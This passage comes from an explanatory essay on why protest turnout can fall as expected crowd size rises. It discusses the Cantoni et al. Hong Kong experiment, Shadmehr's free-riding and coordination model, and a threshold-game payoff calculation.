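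But only 37 students marched. The larger of the two differences depends on a comparison group in which only one person marched. If three more people in that group had marched, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The smaller difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level. When Cantoni and colleagues combined the two groups, the effect was significant at the 1 per cent level, so its direction is more certain than its size.

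The students reported their own attendance, so they could have lied. Cantoni and colleagues checked how frank they were by asking some directly about sensitive opinions and others in a way that hid each person's answer. About 47 per cent openly supported independence for Hong Kong, and the hidden method gave a similar figure. Only support for violence was clearly higher under the hidden method, by 17 percentage points. Students who would admit to supporting independence had little reason to conceal a peaceful march. The students probably were not answering to please the researchers either, because those who heard that marching was popular would then have claimed to march more.

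### Why a larger crowd might keep people at home

Free riding is one of three reasons Cantoni and colleagues suggest for the result. It is tempting if a march needs only enough people to show that the movement is still active. More altruistic students were more likely to march, which fits this explanation.

Another reason is fear of the police. The students thought a larger march was more likely to succeed, but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. Granovetter and Chwe assumed that a crowd protects its members. This may be true once the police have decided to act, but a government that ignores a few thousand marchers may send in the police against half a million.

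Students may also have marched to show their friends what they believed. Joining a small march is better proof of commitment than joining a large one, because fewer half-hearted people do it. Among students who had guessed too high, those who marched after receiving the information had friends who were more strongly anti-government than the friends of those who marched without it. This evidence is thin, since only eleven students marched without the information.

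The experiment separates beliefs about turnout from most of what accompanies them in other field studies, because students received no news about the government and no details of when or where to meet. But it didn't vary common knowledge. Each student received the figure privately and learned nothing about who else had received it. Students also learned nothing about their close friends, whose plans they probably already knew. The result therefore challenges the payoffs in the threshold game, not Chwe's account of how people learn about each other through a network. If the payoffs are wrong for a particular protest, though, we can't use that account to predict which groups will march.

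### Free riding and coordination in the same protest

In *Protest Puzzles*, Shadmehr (2021) offers a way to reconcile the Hong Kong result with models of coordination. Suppose that everyone benefits if a protest succeeds, including those who stay home, and that marching is a burden. A person who cares only about the outcome then has a reason to march only if the others might be exactly one marcher short of success, because only then would her marching change the outcome.

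If there are N others, the protest needs qN of them as well as her, and each marches independently with probability p, the chance that she makes the difference is proportional to

p^(qN) × (1 − p)^((1−q)N).

Her participation is most likely to matter when p = q, where the expected number of other marchers equals the number needed. A rise in p makes her participation more likely to matter when p is below q, but less likely when p is above q, because the others will probably reach that number without her.

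The table shows this for a group of eleven people and two protests, one that needs three marchers in total and one that needs nine.

| Chance that each of the others marches | Her chance of making the difference, three needed | Her chance of making the difference, nine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 12% | 1% |
| 60% | 1% | 12% |
| 80% | Under 0.1% | 30% |

She has less reason to march as the others become keener in the first protest, but more reason in the second. Shadmehr concludes that free riding dominates when a protest has modest aims and needs relatively few people, while coordination dominates when it aims to overthrow a strong regime. The 2016 march fits the first description because its organisers wanted to denounce Hong Kong's head of government and win support for democratic parties before an election. Shadmehr's example of the second is the period before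 the Iranian revolution of 1979.

It is less clear where the line between the two falls. In Shadmehr's full model, people's costs of protesting are related, so each person uses her own cost to guess how many others will march. If costs vary symmetrically around a single peak, free riding dominates whenever a protest can succeed with fewer than half of the citizens. Taken literally, this condition covers almost every protest in history, including most successful revolutions. The model is more plausible if "citizens" means only those who would seriously consider taking part.

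Protest is also harder to explain in a large city, where one person is unlikely to change the outcome. In Shadmehr's equilibrium, a person undecided about whether to march has a 1 in N + 1 chance of making the difference, where N is the number of other people who could march. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1971 that revolutions should never happen because this chance is so small. Shadmehr's answer is that people care about each other. If a person values each fellow citizen's gain from success at a small amount b, the total value she places on success grows with the population about as fast as her chance of making the difference shrinks. Her expected benefit from marching therefore stays close to b, and she marches if the burden of doing so is smaller than that.

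This explains how someone in a large city might march to affect the result. It is harder to believe that students in Hong Kong each thought their own attendance might decide the result of a march that drew about 26,000 people. A student could fear a crackdown or want to prove their commitment without believing this, so these may be better explanations of the experiment.

Adding a public benefit to the threshold game shows how the two motives combine. A marcher still gains 1 if enough people join and loses z if too few do, but success is now also worth B to everyone, including those who stay home. Let p now be the chance that enough others join to reach her threshold with her included, and let π be the chance that they would fall exactly one short without her. If success requires the same number of people as her threshold, her gain from marching rather than staying home is

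p(1 + z) − z + Bπ.

The part before Bπ is the same as in the original game and never falls as others become more likely to march. The Bπ term rises at first and then falls. Suppose three of eleven people are enough, z = 1 and B = 10. As the chance that each of the others marches rises from 20 to 60 per cent, her gain from marching drops from about 3.3 to 1.1. If marching also takes up an afternoon that she values at 2, she marches at 20 per cent and stays home at 60 per cent. With B = 0, her gain would have risen from about 0.2 to 1.0.

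Chwe's game therefore remains a good model where taking part brings its own reward, or where the crowd is so large that π is negligible and people don't value the public benefit enough to make up for it. Cantoni and colleagues expect high turnout to put people off mainly in long-running movements under governments that allow some dissent. There, keeping the movement visible may be an aim in itself, and a modest march is fairly safe. They expect high turnout to encourage others to join in a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat. If protest is illegal and a crackdown is certain at any size, a larger crowd can only reduce the risk to each person in it.

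The same network could then have different effects depending on the setting. In a dictatorship, friends who learn that they are all willing to march may be able to do so for the first time. In a movement like Hong Kong's in 2016, the same discovery might lead some of them to stay home because they expect the march to be large enough without them.
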